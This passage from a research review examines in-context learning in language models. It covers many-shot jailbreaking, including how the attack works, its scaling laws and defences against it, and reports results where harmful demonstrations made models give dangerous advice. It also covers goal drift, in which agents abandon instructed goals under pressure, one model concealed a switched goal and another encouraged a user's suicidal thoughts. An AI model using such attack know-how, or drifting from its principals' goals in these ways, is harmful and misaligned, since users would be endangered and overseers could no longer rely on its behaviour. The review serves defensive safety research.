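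Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains and whether it will still apply as post-training becomes more extensive. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) complicates the account by proposing that harmful fine-tuning can both select a bad persona and damage the model's ability to tell personas apart. Models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when answering questionnaires in character, and their answers varied more between repetitions. A prompt can't cause such lasting damage, so in-context experiments may isolate persona selection better than fine-tuning experiments do.

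Afonin and colleagues instead propose that their results come from a conflict between producing safe answers and following the pattern in the context. To test this, they added a short instruction to the prompts with false statements. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to prioritise safety cut its rate from 24.2% to 1.2%, and telling it to prioritise the context raised the rate to 41.2%. In Grok 4, the safety instruction lowered the rate from 7.7% to 4.1%, but the context instruction made almost no difference.

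The models' written reasoning also suggests a conflict. Of 264 reasoning texts that preceded misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. When an untrained diver asked what could go wrong on a solo trip, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that "providing safety warnings would break the pattern" and then answered that nothing bad would happen. Written reasoning may not accurately describe how a model reached its answer, but this text reads more like a model completing an exercise than a character who wishes the diver harm.

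The type of false statement also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.6% of the time after conspiracy theories, but only 3.1% after logical falsehoods, such as a denial that all positive numbers are positive. The difference makes more sense if the model infers something about the speaker, since people who spread conspiracy theories are probably worse sources of advice. If it had inferred only that it should answer incorrectly, logical falsehoods should have led to misaligned answers at least as often. Afonin and colleagues treat this comparison as tentative because the categories overlap.

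The conflict and persona explanations address partly different questions. A conflict can explain why safety training fails to prevent a harmful answer, but not how a pattern in statements about rainfall extends to a question about diving. To do that, the model must first extract something general from the examples, such as a rule to give wrong answers or an unreliable character, so the conflict explanation relies on some form of task inference. The priority instructions do not distinguish the two explanations, because an instruction to put safety first is also evidence about how the Assistant behaves.

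### Examples to continue and documents to consult

Persona selection predicts that harmful text should matter mainly when it is evidence about the Assistant. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this by presenting the same harmful answers either as demonstrations of how to respond or as documents to consult. The answers gave advice on finance or extreme sports, with ten sets of eight for each subject, and the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions. With the financial advice, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned when the harmful answers were presented as demonstrations, compared with 0.6% when they were presented as documents. With the extreme sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The difference remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions least related to either subject.

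The question-and-answer format could not explain the difference, because the rate was below 1% when Liu and colleagues kept that format but labelled the pairs as negative examples or as reports about other people. Asking the model to continue the style of a set of documents produced misalignment only when the documents were harmful. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would also produce this last result, so their experiments show when bad behaviour spreads but do not establish the mechanism.

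The effect also depends heavily on the model. It was weaker in Grok 4.1, and a small test found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. To show the effect, a model must infer the bad pattern and act on it. These results don't show which step failed in the resistant models.

Two further results from Liu and colleagues fit poorly with the equation of Bigelow and colleagues. With financial advice, Gemini's rate was about 40% with two to eight examples but only 7.8% with 64, and refusals became more frequent. The equation can't produce this fall, because every consistent example raises the log odds. However, Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so they couldn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effects of their content and length. They also found a direction in the activations of gpt-oss-20B that was associated with harmful text the model was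 given to continue. Steering along it did not reliably increase or reduce misalignment, so a direction associated with a behaviour does not necessarily control it.

### What simple retrieval cannot explain

Copying or averaging the demonstrated answers cannot produce these results, because no example about rainfall or bullfighting contains advice to gamble. Retrieval that gives weight only to similar questions would also have little effect on answers to unrelated ones, but the effect in the susceptible Gemini models was large.

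More abstract retrieval could still explain the spread, if attention heads treat every exchange with the Assistant as similar and copy a feature such as "unreliable answer". To explain Liu and colleagues' results, those heads would also have to ignore the same feature in documents and in pairs labelled as negative examples, which would be much the same as inferring the Assistant's character.

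## Many-shot jailbreaking under the two explanations

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long series of harmful demonstrations to overcome a model's safety training. It became practical during 2023, when the maximum prompt length grew from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how the attack's effect changes with the number of demonstrations in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*.

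On questions about deceiving people, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers about 1% of the time or less with up to eight demonstrations, but 37% of the time with 64 and 73% with 205. On a questionnaire about psychopathy, five models from four developers almost always gave the psychopathic answer after more than 128 demonstrations.

### The scaling law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of additional demonstrations follows a power law:

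−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, P is the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer, and E is an average over questions and prompts. The left side is the model's loss on harmful answers, so a lower value means a more effective attack. The other terms describe the curve:

- C sets the height of the curve when there are few demonstrations. With one demonstration, the loss is C + K.
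- α is the rate of learning from the prompt. A larger α means that the loss falls faster.
- K is a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses, however long the prompt.

Suppose C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The loss is 8 with one demonstration, 2 with 16 and 1 with 64, so the typical probability of the harmful answer rises from 0.0003 to 0.14 and then 0.37. If safety training doubled C, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a loss of 1 would rise from 64 to 256, or to 4,096 if it halved α instead.

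The law is easiest to interpret for questionnaires, where an answer is a single word. A long harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is tiny even if the model is sure to comply. The measured losses for such answers were in the hundreds, and they are a better guide to the trend than to the chance of success.

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks, using six sets of questions about general knowledge, logic and common sense. They suggest that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. If so, it would be hard to block the attack without making models worse at learning from useful examples.

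In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α, so they learned faster from the prompt. This pattern may not hold for other model families. For an older family, a law in which size affects only the starting loss fitted two harmless datasets well, although it failed on the psychopathy questions.

Safety training had a more consistent effect. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, made harmful answers less likely at the start, but neither reduced α. Anil and colleagues then trained models to answer harmlessly after prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested them with up to 30. This also raised the starting loss but left α almost unchanged. K did not change significantly either, so they found no sign that the attack would stop improving beyond some prompt length.

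### Retrieval and inference can both produce the curve

Anil and colleagues showed that a simple attention circuit can produce a power law. In their toy model, early layers summarise each demonstration as a vector, one attention head averages these vectors with equal weights, and later layers depend on the demonstrations only through that average. An induction head continuing a repeated sequence is a special case.

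With few demonstrations, the average vector varies a lot from prompt to prompt, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If the later layers responded linearly to the average, this variation would cancel out over many prompts. If the response is curved, some of the variation's effect remains in the expected response. For example, if each vector is a single number with mean v and variance σ², and the response is the square of the average, the expected response is v² + σ²/n. The gap between this and its limit, v², shrinks as a power law in n with an exponent of 1.

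This is weak support for retrieval, because the measured exponents varied with model size, which the toy model doesn't explain. The averaged vectors could also encode almost anything. Anil and colleagues based the toy model on research into task vectors, so the head may be averaging task descriptions instead of copying answers.

On the inference account, safety training made it improbable that the assistant would comply with harmful requests, and every demonstration is evidence that the assistant in this conversation does comply. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model does Bayesian inference over its context, some sufficiently long prompt can draw out any behaviour it is capable of.

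Under simple Bayesian updating, where each demonstration multiplies the odds of compliance by the same amount, the loss would fall exponentially once compliance became likely, not as a power law. But an average of exponential curves over many questions can look like a power law, because the questions with fast learning soon contribute almost nothing and the slow ones remain. If the decay rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard distribution over positive numbers), the average is exactly C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α), where n_c is a constant. Anil and colleagues found that this formula, with a floor K added, fit the psychopathy results well even for short prompts. We therefore cannot use the shape of the curve to decide between the two explanations.

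### Narrow and varied demonstrations

A better test is whether demonstrations on one topic affect answers on another. Anil and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 2.0 questions about deception. The attack failed when all the demonstrations concerned discrimination, but demonstrations drawn from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. In most other categories, varied demonstrations from outside the topic were less effective than demonstrations on the topic, but their effect still grew with their number.

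Simple retrieval doesn't easily explain this result. A plain average of the demonstrated answers would be "comply" in both cases, so both prompts should have worked. If the model gave weight only to demonstrations on the same topic as the question, both should have failed.

Task inference explains the difference more naturally. Consider two assistants, one that gives harmful answers only about discrimination and another that gives them on every topic. Demonstrations about discrimination fit both equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two. If the narrow assistant was 20 times as probable at the start, the probability of the general one cannot exceed about 5%, however many of these demonstrations the prompt contains. Demonstrations on varied topics rule out the narrow assistant but remain consistent with the general one.

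A broader notion of similarity could still explain the result. A varied set is more likely to include a demonstration close to the question, since a request to spread false rumours may resemble one about illegal trade more than one about discrimination. But the similarity can't be so broad that the model treats all harmful requests as alike, because then the narrow set would have worked too. An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing narrow and varied sets whose closest demonstrations are equally similar to the question.

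Narrow demonstrations do sometimes affect answers on unrelated subjects, as the bad financial advice did in Gemini. But Gemini's safety training may differ from Claude 2.0's, and most of those questions were ones a model would normally answer. Topic can matter even in Gemini. Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieve documents from a collection in which half the advice was harmful, and told it to continue in the documents' style. It gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of questions about finance, but misaligned answers to only 4.5% of a broad set of questions. Both explanations can fit this result, because a predictor that is uncertain how far a character's bad behaviour extends will also predict the worst behaviour close to the examples.

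### A Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the inference account into a formula that can be fitted to data. In slightly different notation, the expected probability of another answer like those demonstrated is

(ρ₊·p₊^(sn+1) + ρ₋·p₋^(sn+1)) / (ρ₊·p₊^(sn) + ρ₋·p₋^(sn))

The demonstrated behaviour has prior probability ρ₊ and gives such an answer probability p₊. The alternative behaviour has prior ρ₋ and gives it probability p₋. The constant s is the learning speed, which allows a demonstration to count as more or less than one full update. The log odds of the demonstrated behaviour are then

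log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + s·n·log(p₊/p₋)

This has the same form as the equation for personas in the previous section, without steering or a discount on later examples.

In the formula, safety training could work by reducing either the prior odds of the harmful behaviour or the learning speed, s. Suppose p₊ = 0.9, p₋ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, and the harmful behaviour starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. It becomes the more probable behaviour after 32 demonstrations. Either reducing the prior odds to 1 in a million or halving the learning speed raises this number to 63, but only a learning speed of zero would keep the harmful behaviour improbable at every prompt length. Identifying which quantity has changed therefore requires the whole curve, because either change can have the same effect on the number of demonstrations needed for a successful attack.

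Arora and colleagues first fitted their law to small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, which mixes five hidden tasks. They then fine-tuned the models on one task to suppress the other four, and tried to bring those four back with demonstrations. Modest fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply towards the favoured task but left the models' knowledge of the others largely intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, had a deeper effect, reducing the probabilities that the models gave to correct answers on every task, including the favoured one. With enough of it, all the scaling laws fitted poorly.

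Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour on harmful requests and three personality questionnaires. But with enough demonstrations, the fitted posterior for the harmful behaviour approached certainty in both versions. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training changes the starting point but not the rate of learning.

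The good fit does not prove that the models are Bayesian, because other curves fit about as well. Across seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no theory behind it. But when Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of the small models' curves, the Bayesian law predicted the rest best, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law.

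### Adding refusals and warnings

The best defence depends on which explanation is right. If a model copies the answers of similar examples, a developer should remove the demonstrations, make them harder to match or add refusals for the model to copy instead. If the model uses the demonstrations to infer what kind of assistant it is, the developer should change what it infers from them, for example by telling it that someone else wrote them.

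Anil and colleagues tested a defence of each kind against prompts with 205 demonstrations. Placing 20 refusals at the start reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%. A plain average over the examples predicts about 56%, because 205 of the 225 would still be harmful answers. But task inference also predicts a small change, since 20 refusals are weak evidence against 205 harmful answers.

Adding warnings before and after the demonstrations that the model might be facing a trick cut the attack's success rate to 2%. The warnings contained no answers to copy, so the result fits task inference better than similarity retrieval. But a model could also obey a warning because it was trained to follow instructions, however it learns from the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests.

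Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result in Gemini with a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence. In four tests, 40% to 56% of answers were misaligned without the message, and none of the 105 answers in each test were misaligned with it. Gemini could still use facts from the marked text. The researchers did not test the message against attacks designed to get around it.

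The position of a refusal in the prompt can matter more than the number of refusals. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example of a refusal to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final question.

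Chen and colleagues interpret the attack as implicit fine-tuning on harmful examples, which the refusal counteracts. They found that the activations for a fixed harmful question moved steadily towards those for harmless questions as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16. But task inference would also produce this shift, and the position effect fits their account poorly. Their formula adds up the contributions of the examples, so a refusal should work equally well in any position. A token's activations in these models also depend only on the text before it, so a refusal placed after the question cannot change the activations at the question. A simpler possibility is that a recent refusal restores the default response from safety training.

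The defence had only small side effects in these tests. Llama refused 9.2% of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 9.0%, and its average score on seven measures of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. With MUSE, a rival defence that fine-tunes the model, the attack succeeded 25.0% of the time, and refusals of those harmless requests rose to 28.0%.

### Fine-tuning and input sanitisation

Fine-tuning can work better than these figures suggest. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, some of them attacks followed by a proper answer and the rest ordinary conversations. They also tried input sanitisation, in which the service deletes any markers in a user's text that separate user turns from assistant turns. The table gives the share of answers to their longest prompts (up to 48 demonstrations) that Claude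 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

| Attack | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Unlike in Anil and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning also flattened the curve. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to about zero. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the sanitised attacks they included in the training data. Without these, the model did not generalise beyond the attacks it had seen. The difference from Anil and colleagues' results could also come from the small model and short prompts. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope remained negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again at about 256 demonstrations,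 roughly four times as much text as the model can accept. They also suspect that sanitisation worked partly because a model of this size has trouble recognising an imitation dialogue, so sanitisation may protect larger models less.

After fine-tuning, the model learned to label digits as odd or even from examples in the prompt as well as it had before. The training had therefore changed its response to demonstrations of misconduct without weakening its general ability to learn from examples. Task inference can explain this if the model no longer treats those demonstrations as evidence about itself. Under similarity retrieval, the attention heads would have to ignore matches in an attack while still using them in an ordinary task.

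Fine-tuning did not increase unnecessary refusals and had no significant effect on a standard test of conversation, but it changed the model's style in long, harmless chats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of answers from these chats and rated the original model's answer better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering, with vectors meant to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's. Weak steering did not stop the attack, and strong steering also disrupted normal use of the prompt.

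### Classifiers and current models

A developer can also put a separate system in front of the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added new classifiers, which it describes as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and stop the main model from responding. This defence does not depend on whether the main model retrieves similar examples or infers a task. Hundreds of harmful exchanges in one prompt should also be easier to detect than a single carefully worded request. However, the classifiers can block legitimate requests that resemble misuse, especially in fields such as cybersecurity, where Fable 5's safeguards restrict what it will do.

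Published assessments of current models rarely measure many-shot attacks separately. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, but that single score covers deception and other faults as well as cooperation with misuse. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low and attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The best direct measurements here come from older models. Chen and colleagues found that many-shot attacks succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that their single refusal reduced this to 4–5%.

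Counts of all types of jailbreak suggest that resistance has improved. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 techniques from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. But Anthropic also wrote, in a statement quoted by 0DIN, that it suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance.

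## Whether a goal in the prompt holds through a long context

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. Its actions stay in the context and serve as demonstrations, like the ones an attacker writes in a many-shot jailbreak. A one-paragraph instruction may therefore be followed by tens of thousands of tokens of the agent's own behaviour. Goal drift is a gradual departure from that instruction.

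### What counts as having a goal

An agent that buys shares in a solar company every quarter might be pursuing low emissions or repeating its last purchase. The difference appears when circumstances change. If the solar company leaves the market, an agent with the goal looks up the other companies' emissions and buys shares in the cleanest. If an email praises an oil company's profits, the agent still chooses the cleanest company. If a colleague interrupts with an unrelated request, the agent deals with it and then returns to the portfolio. Here, a prompt counts as having given a model a goal if the model's behaviour serves that goal in new situations, despite distractions and after interruptions. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't require the model to have desires.

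In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interrupted navigation agents with a more urgent instruction. The agents then had to continue the original task from a new position, where the view and the available routes might have changed, so resuming took more than repeating the last step. Agents with similar overall success rates could still differ in how well they resumed. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), the goal itself changed partway through a web agent's task. The agents' success rate rose quickly over about the first ten actions after the change and then levelled off.

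### What each explanation predicts

Under similarity retrieval, an agent's earlier actions closely match its current situation, so it copies them. Suppose the instruction has a weight of 20 in the average and each earlier action has a weight of 1. After 20 actions, the instruction has half of the total weight, and after 180 it has a tenth. Models also depend more on induction heads late in a context, which would add to this effect. Copying is harmless while the old actions still serve the goal, but it causes drift when the goal requires different ones.

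Under task inference, the instruction is strong early evidence about the goal, and later text can confirm or outweigh it, as in the log-odds equation for personas. Suppose an instruction to minimise emissions gives that goal log odds of 6 over maximising profit. Each purchase of a clean company adds 1, and each purchase of a profitable polluter subtracts 1. Six purchases of profitable polluters in a row would make the two goals equally probable.

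Both explanations therefore predict that lapses lead to more lapses. Their predictions differ for actions that follow the instruction. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to maximise profit until the fund reaches a certain size, and to minimise emissions after that. An obedient agent buys profitable polluters at first, as a pure profit-seeker would. Those purchases are equally likely from either agent (a likelihood ratio of 1), so an ideal Bayesian would switch to minimising emissions as easily after 64 of them as after two. An agent that copies its earlier actions would find it harder to switch with every purchase.

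### The simulated investment fund

In *Technical Report*, an evaluation of goal drift in agents, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated fund. The system prompt set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions. In each simulated quarter, the agent read the news, received a budget and a list of stocks, and used tools to look up emissions, buy and sell. The fast-growing stocks had high emissions, so the agent could not serve both goals at once.

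In some runs, the agent also came under pressure to pursue the other goal, though no message directly told it to switch. It read about competitors doing better and received emails from unhappy investors. Colleagues also sent it technical questions as a distraction. Once it began to drift, it saw articles praising the new strategy.

The researchers measured drift in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

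- Drift through action compares the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a test run and in a baseline run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction applies when the agent has to change goals. It is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that the agent should have sold, minus the same share in the baseline run.

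Negative results count as 0, and each score is an average over 20 runs.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. Drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A stronger prompt, with the goal described as the agent's "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the alternative, nearly eliminated the drift.

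The stronger prompt worked less well when the agent had to change its behaviour. In the goal-switching test, the prompt told the agent to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The researchers set in advance how long the fund would take to reach this threshold, from 2 to 64 quarters, but the agent had to check for itself whether the fund had reached it.

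Models drifted more when the profit phase was longer, and they drifted more through inaction than through action. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. It never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 quarters, or roughly 90,000 tokens.

### Distance from the instruction or exposure to examples

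A longer profit phase moves the instruction further back in the context and adds more examples of profit-seeking. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token, then applied pressure as before. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

Next, they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a meaningless sentence. An agent that copied this sentence could not use its tools and would get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, mostly in the models that had drifted in the original test. In a third experiment, they cleared the context after the profit phase but left the portfolio as it was. The length of the phase then made no significant difference to drift, which rules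 out the growing complexity of the portfolio as the cause.

Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they match patterns in their context. But they call the evidence from the meaningless replies only suggestive. They had five phase lengths to compare for each model, and most correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of context length from the effect of the examples in the context more cleanly. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then tested it at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous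 total, even if that total was wrong.

With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Each turn required a new sum, so they could not have done this just by copying a wrong answer. They picked up a tendency to make mistakes, which looks more like inferring an unreliable character than copying outputs. Sinha and colleagues similarly compare it to drift towards an error-prone personality. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering did not show the effect.

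### Whether the agent infers a new goal

Copying explains the effect of the profit phase's length better than ideal inference does, because the instruction already accounted for the agent's early purchases. A simpler failure could also contribute, in which the agent doesn't notice that the fund has reached $5 billion and keeps maximising profit, believing that it is following its instructions.

The experiment with meaningless replies doesn't distinguish similarity retrieval from task inference. A newly inferred profit goal can't explain the result, because an agent writing nonsense isn't pursuing profit. But the agent could have inferred that its task was to reply with nonsense, much as a model that sees only "cat" labels could infer that the answer is always "cat".

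Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goals at the end of each run, and the answers largely matched the agents' behaviour. Without outside pressure, agents that misstated their goal usually described a mixture of profit and low emissions. Under pressure, those that misstated it named profit alone much more often. In one such run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly recited both phases of its instructions, then wrote that it was now maximising performance. It could still access the instructions but no longer treated them as binding. This fits the explanation that the model inferred a new goal better than the explanation that it forgot the old one, although it could also have based its answer on its recent actions.

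Copying is least plausible as an explanation of how drift begins under pressure, because an agent that has only bought in line with its goal has no contrary purchases of its own to copy. The emails, however, do give it evidence that the fund's investors want something else.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Agents worked through 12 requests under a rule in the system prompt, while comments in the code argued against it. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security, the model drifted little towards efficiency.

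If agents only copied their earlier actions, GPT-5 mini should have stayed obedient, because it obeyed at first. A better explanation is that arguments accumulate as evidence and that training has given the model a prior in favour of security. However, the direction of drift varied between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy. Some comments also did more than argue, such as a mandatory notice, supposedly prompted by auditors, that forbade the code the system prompt required. An agent that obeyed this notice was choosing between two apparent authorities rather than gradually losing its goal.

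### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models released in 2025. The models' goal was to make a profit, and they faced pressure to favour the environment. Over 30 quarters, GPT-4o mini drifted from the profit goal, while GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely drifted.

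The researchers then gave these models the transcript of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reasoned in writing usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. A model that resists direct pressure can therefore still adopt drift already in its context.

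In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary environmental goal and ten more after it should have returned to profit. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the other models had evidently identified the profit goal, since they invested new money in profitable stocks, but they did not sell the environmental stocks they already owned.

Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. When the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget, GPT-5 mini went from partial to consistent recovery in the first handover test. The other models' results changed little.

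Models can also continue their past behaviour after their instructions change. Menon and colleagues had each model maximise profit for 15 quarters, then replaced this with the environmental goal in the system prompt without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although Claude usually switched when it used written reasoning. Copying easily explains the failures, but inference does too, because 15 quarters of profit-seeking are evidence against the new instruction.

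Obeying the instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, is evidently a different ability from recovering after a long series of wrong actions. The researchers gave models a system prompt that set the profit goal, then a user message that asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually obeyed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen in several tests.

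Inherited drift was weaker in a second simulation, in which agents ordered a hospital queue by insurance status while messages urged them to put the sickest patients first. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. They ran only five versions of each hospital test, and their trading tests used a single drifting transcript for the first handover, so the model rankings are provisional.

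### Instructions and personas in long conversations

Models also drift in ordinary conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models kept to a user's rules about style and format over 50 turns. With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. With three rules from the start, average accuracy fell by 38%. It fell by 63% when the user added the rules one at a time, partly because the model had to satisfy three rules at the end and only one at the beginning.

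Even so, after the third rule arrived, models did worse than if they had received all three at the start. Copying could explain this, because every reply written before a rule was added is an example of not following it. But if models were copying, they should also have followed a replacement rule poorly at first. Instead, when the user replaced one rule with another, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. A new instruction can evidently outweigh many contrary examples, at least briefly. Accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation.

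The subject of a conversation also affects whether the model keeps its default persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts early work that found significant persona drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of drift inside three newer models. They built a direction the way a steering vector is built, by contrasting the ordinary assistant with many other characters, and used it to measure how close each model was to its default persona.

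Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end of this direction, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Length alone can't explain this drift, because it depended on the subject. The pattern fits task inference better, since an intimate conversation is evidence that the model is playing a confidant.

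Drift doesn't always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models' predictions with those of GPT-4.1 on the same conversations and found that the gap fluctuated around a steady level. The paper attributes this to a restoring force, because a large gap tended to shrink on the next turn. But random variation around a fixed average would produce the same pattern. Pure noise would produce a slope of −1 in the paper's regressions, and the slopes without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The conversations were also short, with only eight turns in one of the two tasks, so drift could still build up over longer ones.

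### Restating the goal and shortening the history

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. In customer-service simulations, Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. These reminders narrowed the gap with GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But in a rewriting task, reminders slightly increased the estimated long-run gap for Llama 3.1 70B.

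*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about a day at school. Four models scored the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. The table's last column shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline in this score after the second of seven measurements.

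| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Whole persona repeated, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Correction of specific lapses | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

In the last remedy, a separate model compared the student's recent replies with its early behaviour and wrote a short instruction about whatever had changed. Giving the standard reminders only when drift was detected worked no better than giving them at fixed times. Each of these messages stayed in the context for only one reply. When Leins and colleagues repeated the whole persona, the symptoms held steady over the next few turns, then declined again until the next reminder. Some of the decline may also be natural, because a student who has already described a chaotic lesson has less reason to mention it again.

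Reminders can help even when the context is short, so their success doesn't prove that distance was the problem. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they had another task to do in the same reply. Making the instruction more prominent and adding a reminder at the end raised compliance to 90% to 100%, but this approach was unreliable when there were several instructions.

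If a model is copying its own mistakes, removing them from the context should help more than repeating the goal. Sinha and colleagues found that cutting earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors, while asking the model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem. Developers can also change the model's activations directly. Lu and colleagues limited how far activations could move from the assistant persona, which reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable.

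An agent often needs its history, so deleting it isn't always possible, but summarising it removes most of the actions that a model could copy. If the agent has already drifted when it writes the summary, though, it may record the wrong goal as the real one. Leins and colleagues cite work by Robinette and colleagues that tested summaries, repeated instructions and a change to the attention mechanism, and found improvements in compliance of up to 79%.

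## What outlasts the prompt: saved text and training

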